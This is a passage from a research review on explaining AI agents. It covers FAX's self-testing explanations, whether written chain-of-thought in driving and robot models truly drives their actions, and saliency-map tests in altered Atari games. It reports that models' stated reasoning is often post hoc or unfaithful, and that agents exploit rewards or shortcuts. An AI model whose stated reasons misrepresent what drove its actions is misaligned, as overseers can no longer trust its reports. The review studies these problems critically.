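Kim and colleagues let a language model write freely but make it test what it has written. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), treats a draft explanation as a set of hypotheses about the agent. The language model works in five steps:

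1. It decides what information it needs to answer the user's question.
2. It runs tools that analyse the agent.
3. It drafts an answer.
4. It splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones, with up to three tests for each.
5. It writes the final answer, keeping claims that passed, removing or rewriting those that failed, and leaving out the undecided ones or marking them as uncertain.

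Four tools are available for the draft. The first, SHAP, uses a method based on Shapley values to score the importance of features. The second picks out important moments in the game, and the third searches for counterfactuals. The fourth, State Editing, changes the situation and runs the agent on the result. Only the counterfactual search and State Editing count as tests, because they show what the agent itself does. Kim and colleagues call these two tools "inherently faithful" but acknowledge that such tests address narrow questions and don't fully explain how the agent works.

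If an agent still makes its stone pickaxe after the iron is removed, for example, FAX treats the claim that it wanted iron as refuted. This test can reject a true reason, as with the earlier agent that valued gold but would have gone east without it. State Editing also returns the agent's new Q-values, so the model could detect that the Q-value of making the pickaxe had fallen, but Kim and colleagues define refutation by whether the action changes.

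To test FAX, the researchers built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench around their three Crafter agents. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a question. Ten questions are about why the agent did something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, ten about when it would take a certain action, and ten about its plans.

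A language model could rely more on general knowledge with three standard datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending. A plain language model with no analysis tools scored 0.74 for explaining programs trained on these data, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the programs. The plain model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71. The plain model had probably been describing what usually predicts diabetes or reoffending rather than what these programs used.

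### What a score of 0.46 measures

In the main Crafter test, the language model that writes FAX's explanations also evaluates them. It writes five predictions for each explanation. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the situation, and the action the agent should then take if the claim is right. The researchers make the change and run the agent. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actual choice.

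| How the explanation was made | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Fixed steps without checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Fixed steps with self-reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Tool results shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The raw tool results were hard to read, but they scored slightly higher for faithfulness than all the fluent explanations except FAX's. Giving the language model the same tools barely helped, because it turned unreliable results into confident claims. FAX did best on "why" questions, at 0.54, and worst on questions about when the agent would act, at 0.35.

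Kim and colleagues also checked whether FAX gained simply from having a second chance to write. They asked the model to reflect on the same drafts and decide what to keep, revise or remove, without running the agent to test them. Reflection made almost no difference, so rewriting alone does not explain FAX's gain. In this comparison, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

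A score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions drawn from an explanation were right, not that 46% of its statements are true. Even with FAX, then, a reader who relied on these predictions would be wrong more often than right. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy.

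This could favour FAX, whose answers can include the results of changes it has already tried. On the three standard datasets, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that merely repeated a change mentioned in the explanation, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter. They also didn't compare FAX with a model that could run the agent as many extra times without targeting particular claims. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more information about the agent rather than from removing false claims.

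The size of the improvement also depends on the evaluator. When a smaller language model wrote the predictions, FAX scored 0.28 and the best alternative 0.17. Both evaluators came from the same model family, and no people took part, so it isn't known whether FAX helps human listeners predict what an agent will do. With the checking, FAX processes about 2.6 times as much text as it does without it. The checking works only where someone can change the agent's input meaningfully. This makes removing the iron easy for the Crafter agents, which receive 104 named features, such as the contents of a map square or the amount of wood in the inventory. For an agent that sees only camera images, someone would first have to build a tool to make such changes.

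## The case for agents that reason in words before acting

The explainers in the previous section explain an agent's choice after the agent has made it. An agent built on a language model can write a chain of thought first, then produce an action with both the observation and that text as input. If the text helps produce the action, the agent has stated its reasons while deciding, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

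Several recent robots and driving systems reason in words before acting. They run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate human demonstrations first, and then improve them with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of that name and argues for reasoning first because other software can check the stated plan while the car is driving, people can read it, and good reasoning can earn reward in training. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only a path.

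### Correcting a robot by editing its text

If an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the actions. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a person could interrupt a robot once during a task and comment on its behaviour. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the comment, and the robot used the new version for the next five steps. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose from 32% to 80%.

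Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran a more controlled test on a simulated robot arm. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the arm could distinguish them only through language. The researchers changed the object in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and let the model reason from the altered version. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with what it writes when given the correct one. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The correct goal appeared only in the replacement reasoning, so that reasoning must have guided the arm's actions.

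With a wrong instruction and correct reasoning, success was still 38 points below its normal level. When the instruction was correct and the reasoning wrong, success fell by only 20.8 points, compared with 85.8 when both were wrong. The arm seems to follow both texts, so its reasoning is only part of what drives its actions. Inserting text by hand might also disturb the arm, and Trinh and colleagues did not measure how much this affected success.

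### How a decision could bypass the text

The competing explanation is that the text doesn't affect the model's decision. The model may select an action before it generates any text, or compute the action from the camera images without using the text.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early decisions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The probes predicted a language model's final answer just before it began its chain of thought. They scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shifting the internal activity in the direction the probe had found often changed the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early signs of whether a model would use a tool. Shifting the corresponding activity flipped 7% to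 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares driving models trained with and without different kinds of information. Removing the chain of thought barely changed the quality of their plans, while removing data about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse.

*Why2Speak* reports a test in which its main model does not appear to decide before it reasons. The model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with a score of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 a classifier achieved from the words of the conversation alone. The probe's score stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

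The content of the reasoning also had some effect. Replacing all of it with filler changed 40.3% of decisions, while cutting it off halfway changed 27.7%, about 13 percentage points fewer.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the problem formally for driving. They split the policy into two factors, where *o* is the observation, *z* the text and *a* the action:

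π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The first factor is the probability of writing the text, and the second is the probability of the action given the text and the observation *o*. Because the second factor includes *o*, the action can depend entirely on the camera image even though the text comes first, so the rival reading remains possible.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance but may not be faithful. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained on written reasoning still performed better when they skipped the reasoning during use. Learning to reason had helped them even though they had no written reasoning to guide their actions.

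The driving model of Foutter and colleagues writes three steps. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a manoeuvre (z₂) and names a decision, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right" (z₃). In a faithful policy, as they define it, each step depends only on the one before:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

They define mechanistic faithfulness by an intervention. If someone overwrites a step, everything after it must follow from the new version. For the last step, this means:

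p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

Here "do" marks a deliberate change. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the camera image originally led it to stay in its lane.

Taken literally, this is too strict for a real car. The words "turn right" don't give the kerb's position, so the car still needs the image to plan its path. A more practical version would let the image affect how the car carries out a decision, but not which decision it carries out.

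### Agreement without dependence

Overwriting steps is generally impractical as a training method, so Foutter and colleagues also define a weaker property, behavioural faithfulness, which a judge can assess without intervening. The judge checks whether the scene description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. The reasoning passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

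They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes, assuming a perfect judge. The policy produces each step from the one before, so each step should agree with the previous one, and the agreement carries along the chain. But this assumes the model uses words in their ordinary sense. A car that always went left after writing "turn right" would depend completely on its text and still fail the check.

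Passing the check, however, doesn't prove that a policy is mechanistically faithful. Suppose a car brakes whenever the vehicle ahead shows its brake lights, but its text always mentions the red traffic light that the vehicle ahead is stopping for. The text and the path agree every time, yet overwriting the text wouldn't change the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found something close to this in a real model. They changed the meaning of each model's text in three ways, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". They measured how much further this moved the path than a harmless paraphrase did, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the car's original path ended on the side its text had named. Three models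 drove in the same set of scenes:

| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of changing the meaning | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89% | 1–10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 2–15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46% | 14–19% | 0.2% |

The effects are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.

AutoVLA's path usually matched its text, but changing what the text said had less effect than deleting it. The match may instead come from the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives, which could shape both the text and the path.

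Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning. Unlike the version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested, it was trained with reinforcement learning, which may have tied its path more closely to its text. Yet deleting the text changed its path barely more than paraphrasing it did. Misleading text can pull the car off course, but the car seems to drive about as well with no text.

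These percentages probably understate the connection between text and action. Reversing a small nudge should move a car much less than removing its visual input. A car that nudges left on a road bending right can also still end up on the right, which would count as a mismatch.

Text that doesn't determine the action can still contain a good plan. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models in unusual situations such as accidents and road closures. The path a model produced failed to match at least one of its stated steering and acceleration actions in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the researchers used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the stated actions instead, the driving improved for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which drove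 best of the ten. Hiding their text from the part of the network that produces the path barely changed how well they drove.

### Better driving without better reasons

Reinforcement learning for driving usually rewards the path and supervises the text only indirectly. Foutter and colleagues therefore asked whether a model that learns to drive better also learns to reason better. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the camera image and the text from each version, and judged whether the texts differed substantially and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to a human driver's, sideways and along the road.

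Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the reasoning had also improved. But it also improved in scenes where the earlier and later reasoning were equally poor, and in some where the earlier reasoning was better. When the two were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. Their results are compatible with a model that drives without relying on the text it writes, but they don't prove that this is happening. Reinforcement learning might instead have taught the model to carry out the same words better, for instance by braking at the right moment after writing "slow down". The comparison also divides 200 scenes into several groups, some of them small.

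NVIDIA's own results look more favourable. In *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45%, as scored by another model, and consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. This doesn't contradict the 200-scene comparison, because reasoning can improve on average even if driving also improves in some scenes where the reasoning does not.

### A reward for consistency

Foutter and colleagues next tried rewarding consistent reasoning directly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples for consistency and compared a sample of 100 with labels from four human annotators. Gemini's labels matched the human majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of steps. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent.

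During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned reward for staying close to the human path and for following the required format, plus the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. A pair to which Pinocchio assigns a 90% probability of being consistent lowers the reward by about 0.1, while a pair at 10% lowers it by 2.3, so a single clear contradiction brings a large penalty.

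The researchers trained on American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones:

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Path reward plus text-swapping test | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Path reward plus Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result as a 4% gain in faithfulness over the reward for matching expert reasoning and an 18% gain over the path reward. These are percentage-point gains in consistency, which by the paper's definition is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Gemini also judged the final test, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. The text-swapping reward, the only one that used interventions on the text, barely improved consistency, so rewarding a model for depending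 on its text evidently differs from rewarding it for acting consistently with that text.

They also tested whether the models responded to hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, which they added to 66 images using Gemini. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately, with its text and path in agreement, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference between about five scenes and three.

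When the path and the text were scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, but its text did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to the hazard but its stated reasoning did not. Even after training for consistency, the text left out some of what influenced the car's path.

### A better label is not yet a better reason

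*Why2Speak* used a reward that tests dependence on the text:

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The term "dep" is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision. A correct decision therefore earns 30% more if finishing the reasoning changed the decision.

The dataset also labels why each intervention would help, for example to correct a fact or define a concept. The model's stated reason matched this label in 37.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 42.5% after training for accuracy alone, and 47.4% with the added bonus. The label describes the conversation, not what drove the model, so these gains don't show that the stated reasons became more faithful.

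Probes gave no good evidence that the stated reason was present inside the model before it started writing. Probes at the end of the reasoning matched the stated reason more often, but they could have been detecting words the model had just written. The model may still have formed the reason while writing, so these results don't show that the reason was invented. The labels for the stated reasons are also unreliable. Two people who sorted the same 120 explanations into categories agreed on only 38% of them.

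The bonus also did not make decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning. The effect of content, measured against filler text, was 12.6 percentage points before training, and 8, 11 and 6 points in three training runs with the bonus. The reward had no filler control, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of text rather than its content. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace a range of failures to the same tension between what a reward measures and the reasoning quality it is meant to improve.

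Rewarding faithfulness can also interfere with learning the task. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that when a faithfulness reward was added to a correctness reward, the two seemed to cancel each other out, leaving little learning.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its decision

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid the need for a correct reason by creating a known influence on the model's answer. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to help. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should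 leave the word out.

The model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions inserted words that changed its answer or leaves out ones that did not, and 0 otherwise. The training examples contain equal numbers of insertions that change the answer and insertions that don't, so always mentioning them earns no more than never mentioning them. Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between whether the inserted words changed the answer and whether the model mentioned them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

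Scores started near zero. They rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3 after training with single inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 after training with hints about what someone else believed, such as a teacher's opinion. The ability carried over to new datasets, but only weakly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Supervised training, by contrast, taught the models to recognize when an insertion had changed their answer, but they still did not mention it in their explanations.

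The scores may overstate the improvement. Cheah and colleagues used each model's answers before training to label which insertions were influential, and did not update the labels as the model changed. Some of the gain could therefore come from the models' answers changing to match the old labels.

In this method, the model explains an answer it has already given. The goal is what Cheah and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation names what influenced the decision. They distinguish this from causal faithfulness, meaning that the decision depends on the explanation. An agent might therefore learn to report its reasons accurately without writing them before it decides. But the reward covers only the one influence the researchers inserted, so the rest of the explanation can still be wrong.

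## Whether highlighted features still matter when the game is changed

Cheah and colleagues knew what had changed a model's answer because they had inserted the words themselves. A person looking at a saliency map of an Atari agent sees only which parts of the screen are highlighted and has to infer the agent's reason from them. Researchers can test that inference by changing the highlighted feature in the game and checking whether the agent behaves as the explanation predicts.

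### Forty-six claims and three checks

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) looked at how often researchers had run such a test. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

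In a 2019 paper, Annasamy and Sycara tested agents by making small changes to two games. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear the ships. In a separate check, images suggested that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen. Its developers watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

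Other claims were too vague for any experiment to check. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has only 13 cars left to pass. Atrey and colleagues recommend a template that forces a claim to be specific:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

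If a saliency map highlights the bricks in the brick-breaking game Breakout, a researcher might claim that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The researcher can test this claim by changing the game while preserving the concept of a tunnel, then checking whether the saliency map and the agent's behaviour still fit the claim.

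Testing whether a highlighted feature matters requires changing the game itself, not only the picture. Blurring a patch of the screen alters pixels but leaves the bricks and the ball where they were, and it can produce a picture the game would never draw. Sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways changes the game while keeping any tunnel through the wall intact. Moving the player may alter several relevant things at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. Atrey and colleagues made their changes in Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which researchers can set the state directly. They tested three claims, using saliency maps based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

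### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, a player who knocks a tunnel through the wall can send the ball up to the top rows of bricks. Agents learn to do this, and it is one of the best-known examples of apparent strategy in reinforcement learning. The saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it.

If so, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. But the tunnel dimmed when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and brightened when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the brightness still didn't follow the tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel and the bright patch had appeared together at least partly because of where they were on the screen.

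This is good evidence against the claim that the bright patch marks tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about the agent's aim, because the researchers measured the map's brightness and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs its tunnel in the same place might aim at that tunnel well without having learned anything about tunnels elsewhere.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

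In Amidar, the player's character has to cover all the passages of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the character. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. The game always unfolds in the same way, so the agent could infer its progress from the score.

The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they held it fixed, counted it down from 3,000, or, every few steps, either reset it to zero or replaced it with a random number. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers lowered it most. Yet the score's brightness on the maps stayed close to its normal pattern.

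For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at the highest correlation, brightness accounted for less than 8% of the variation in reward, so someone watching only the maps could not have told which agents were about to fail. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are statistically significant, though weak.

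Changing the score did harm the agent's play, however, as one would expect if the agent used it, so highlighting it was not a mistake. But the brightness of the maps did not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would be harmless.

The last claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent pattern. One enemy tended to be brighter when close (a correlation of −0.275 with distance) and another when far away (0.119). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were all close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

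The blurring maps were more misleading. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, a clear link between brightness and distance remained for only one, and it was weak (−0.126). A viewer would have noticed a real pattern in the maps but probably drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause. These results don't show that the agent ignored nearby enemies, because an agent that tracked every enemy equally well at any distance would also produce maps with no such link.

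Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool". The maps can suggest what to test, but they can't replace the test.

### Benchmarks for the maps themselves

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that Atrey and colleagues relied on people inspecting saliency maps to form and check their hypotheses. Huber and colleagues automatically compared five methods that cover or blur parts of the screen, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games.

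Their first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as soon as the output layer is random. Most did, but the blurring maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. This happened because the formula for these maps adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score greatly improved the result.

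In the other test, the researchers hid the entire screen with either black or random noise, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest pixels on the map. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The researchers used randomly generated maps for comparison.

SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed to keep only what bears on the chosen move, did well in Ms. Pac-Man when the cover was black. It scored 1.70 for the advantage of the chosen action, against 0.06 for random maps. When the cover was noise, it scored −0.74, below the random maps' −0.22. When Huber and colleagues also used noise to produce the SARFA maps, the maps' score in the noise test rose to 1.12, but in the black test they did about as well as random maps. In the noise tests for Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat the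 standard version of every method at identifying what favoured the chosen action.

The best method also depended on the question. SARFA was best at finding what made one action better than the others, while covering patches with a plain colour was better at finding what made the situation good or bad overall. A saliency map therefore shows how an agent responds to one particular way of hiding parts of the input, and viewers seldom know which one was used.

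### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the agent and an opponent controlled by the game each use a paddle to hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied an agent whose decisions people can read step by step, and discovered that agents can play Pong well for a surprising reason.

The agent begins with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one, and a decision tree chooses the action by testing these numbers. In one skiing example, the agent steers right because it is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. The researchers train a small neural network and then fit the tree to imitate it, so the tree may differ from the network. But the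 tree plays the game itself, so its tests select each move.

Across nine Atari games, these concept-bottleneck agents scored about as well as agents that learned from pixels, and slightly better in five. However, the researchers made the task easier by reading the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the image.

In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

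Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the concept-bottleneck agents and the pixel agents dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps for the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch, but nothing in the maps suggested that hiding the opponent would ruin the agents' play.

The fault was easy to repair because every input has a name. The researchers removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects, so the agent had to learn without it. The agent then played well whether or not the opponent was visible, by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

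The evidence about the concept-bottleneck agent is very strong: the feature appears in its tree, the agent's play collapses when the feature is hidden, and an agent trained without the feature doesn't have the problem. The evidence about the pixel agents is less complete, since they had never seen a screen with a paddle missing and might have failed for that reason alone. Most of them also collapsed under a gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Another useful test would be to hide the ball and leave the opponent visible, because an agent that relied only on the opponent's paddle should then play as before.

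### Easier games, worse play

The gentler Pong change comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games that Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They alter each game by overwriting its memory as it runs. For example, they freeze the Pong opponent by resetting its vertical position to the previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

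Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of their games, where an agent may do worse simply because the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose mostly changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as difficult. They checked this with about 130 people, who each practised one game and then played both the original and an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

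Agents trained only on the original games usually did much worse. The table shows typical scores before and after some of the changes for three widely used training methods:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
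| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

IMPALA coped best overall, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Some changes did no harm, a few helped a great deal, and the large drops in score don't all have the same cause. The results in the table are therefore more mixed than Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

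In Pong, freezing the opponent removes a cue that the agents had probably been using in place of the ball, so "shortcut" describes their strategy well. In Boxing, turning a boxer red doesn't affect tactics. The pixel agents see the game in greyscale, so the new colour appears to them as a change in brightness, and they may no longer be able to find the boxer. An agent could therefore fail this test even if it had good reasons for its punches. Agents given simple object masks instead of the full picture scored 96 with either colour.

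In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because this earned more. If so, the agents should score near zero when the monkeys are removed, because they lose their source of points. They had learned the behavior that was rewarded, even if it wasn't what the game's designers intended. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their concept-bottleneck agent completed the level.

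Giving agents objects instead of pixels made them largely immune to colour changes, but they often failed when the gameplay changed. In Boxing, for example, the mask-based agent fell from 96 to −65 when the two boxers swapped starting positions, while IMPALA, which learned from pixels, scored 94 both times. The concept-bottleneck agents had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

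### An agent that copes better

The swapped boxers suggest that some agents learn what to do at particular places on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by changing how an agent receives positions. In the game Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right calls for the same move anywhere on the screen. An agent that receives ordinary screen coordinates has to learn that move again for each location. Their agent, ORBiT, receives each object's position relative to the player:

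relative position = object's position − player's position

ORBiT treats velocities the same way. Across 13 Atari games, its typical score was 1.10, where 1 is human level, compared with 0.54 for the same network with screen coordinates. On selected HackAtari changes to the games, ORBiT lost 4% of its score, the same network with screen coordinates lost 30%, and a simpler network with screen coordinates lost 62%.

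The comparison also included a PPO agent that learned from pixels, and it lost only 7%, far less than the drops in the table. The two studies used different sets of games and changes, scored agents differently, and gave their pixel agents different amounts of training. How fragile an agent appears therefore depends heavily on which tests the researchers choose.

In a simpler test, Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture slightly, without cutting off any of the game, and the pixel agent lost 88% of its score. ORBiT was almost unaffected, but its design guaranteed this, since shifting everything equally leaves all the relative positions the same.

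With ORBiT, as with an ESP agent, someone has to decide in advance what matters. In a simple game of tag, ORBiT caught its target 22.4 times per game when positions were given relative to the player, but only 1.4 times when they were given relative to a fixed landmark.

### What a collapse proves

A reasonable defence of saliency maps is that these experiments don't show the maps measured the agent's sensitivity wrongly. The Pong maps did highlight the opponent, and the Amidar agent did depend on the score. The mistakes came from people who saw a bright ball and assumed the agent was following it. Greydanus and colleagues' test with hint pixels fits this view, since their maps correctly showed which agents were using the hints.

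But people have claimed much more for the maps than this defence covers. Most of the 46 claims in the survey were about why an agent did something, not just which pixels affected its output. In Pong, a map with all three objects highlighted fits both an agent that follows the ball and one that uses the opponent as a substitute for it, even though the two behave completely differently once the opponent disappears.

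A second defence is that altered games may be unlike anything the agent met in training, so its failures there may reveal little about its reasons in the original game. The 88% loss from shifting the picture supports this. The game itself had not changed, so a pixel agent can evidently fail badly even when every reason for its moves is still present. In *JAXtari*, a rebuilt collection of Atari games with editable rules, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) again found that PPO agents' scores fell after most changes, including simplifications. But they warn that some changes are not meaningful tests because they alter the game's objective or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

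Comparing several changes can partly answer this objection. Turning every brick in Breakout red alters far more of the screen than turning the paddle and ball red. DQN and PPO agents kept playing when the bricks were red, but almost stopped scoring when the paddle and ball were. Unfamiliar colours alone can't explain this, so the agents must depend more on how the paddle and ball look than on how the bricks look. In Pong, the IMPALA agent stayed ahead of the frozen opponent, so an agent trained only on the original game can play the altered one. The other agents' failure therefore reflects how they had learned to play.

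Anyone who rejects the altered games because they are unfamiliar to the agent would have to reject most saliency maps too. Atrey and colleagues note that blurred patches and masked objects are not "naturalistic" either, and that the network's response to such images may not be meaningful. A Breakout wall with its tunnel further to the left could at least occur in a real game, unlike a screen with a blurred circle in the middle.

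## Whether an exact account of a preference shows its cause

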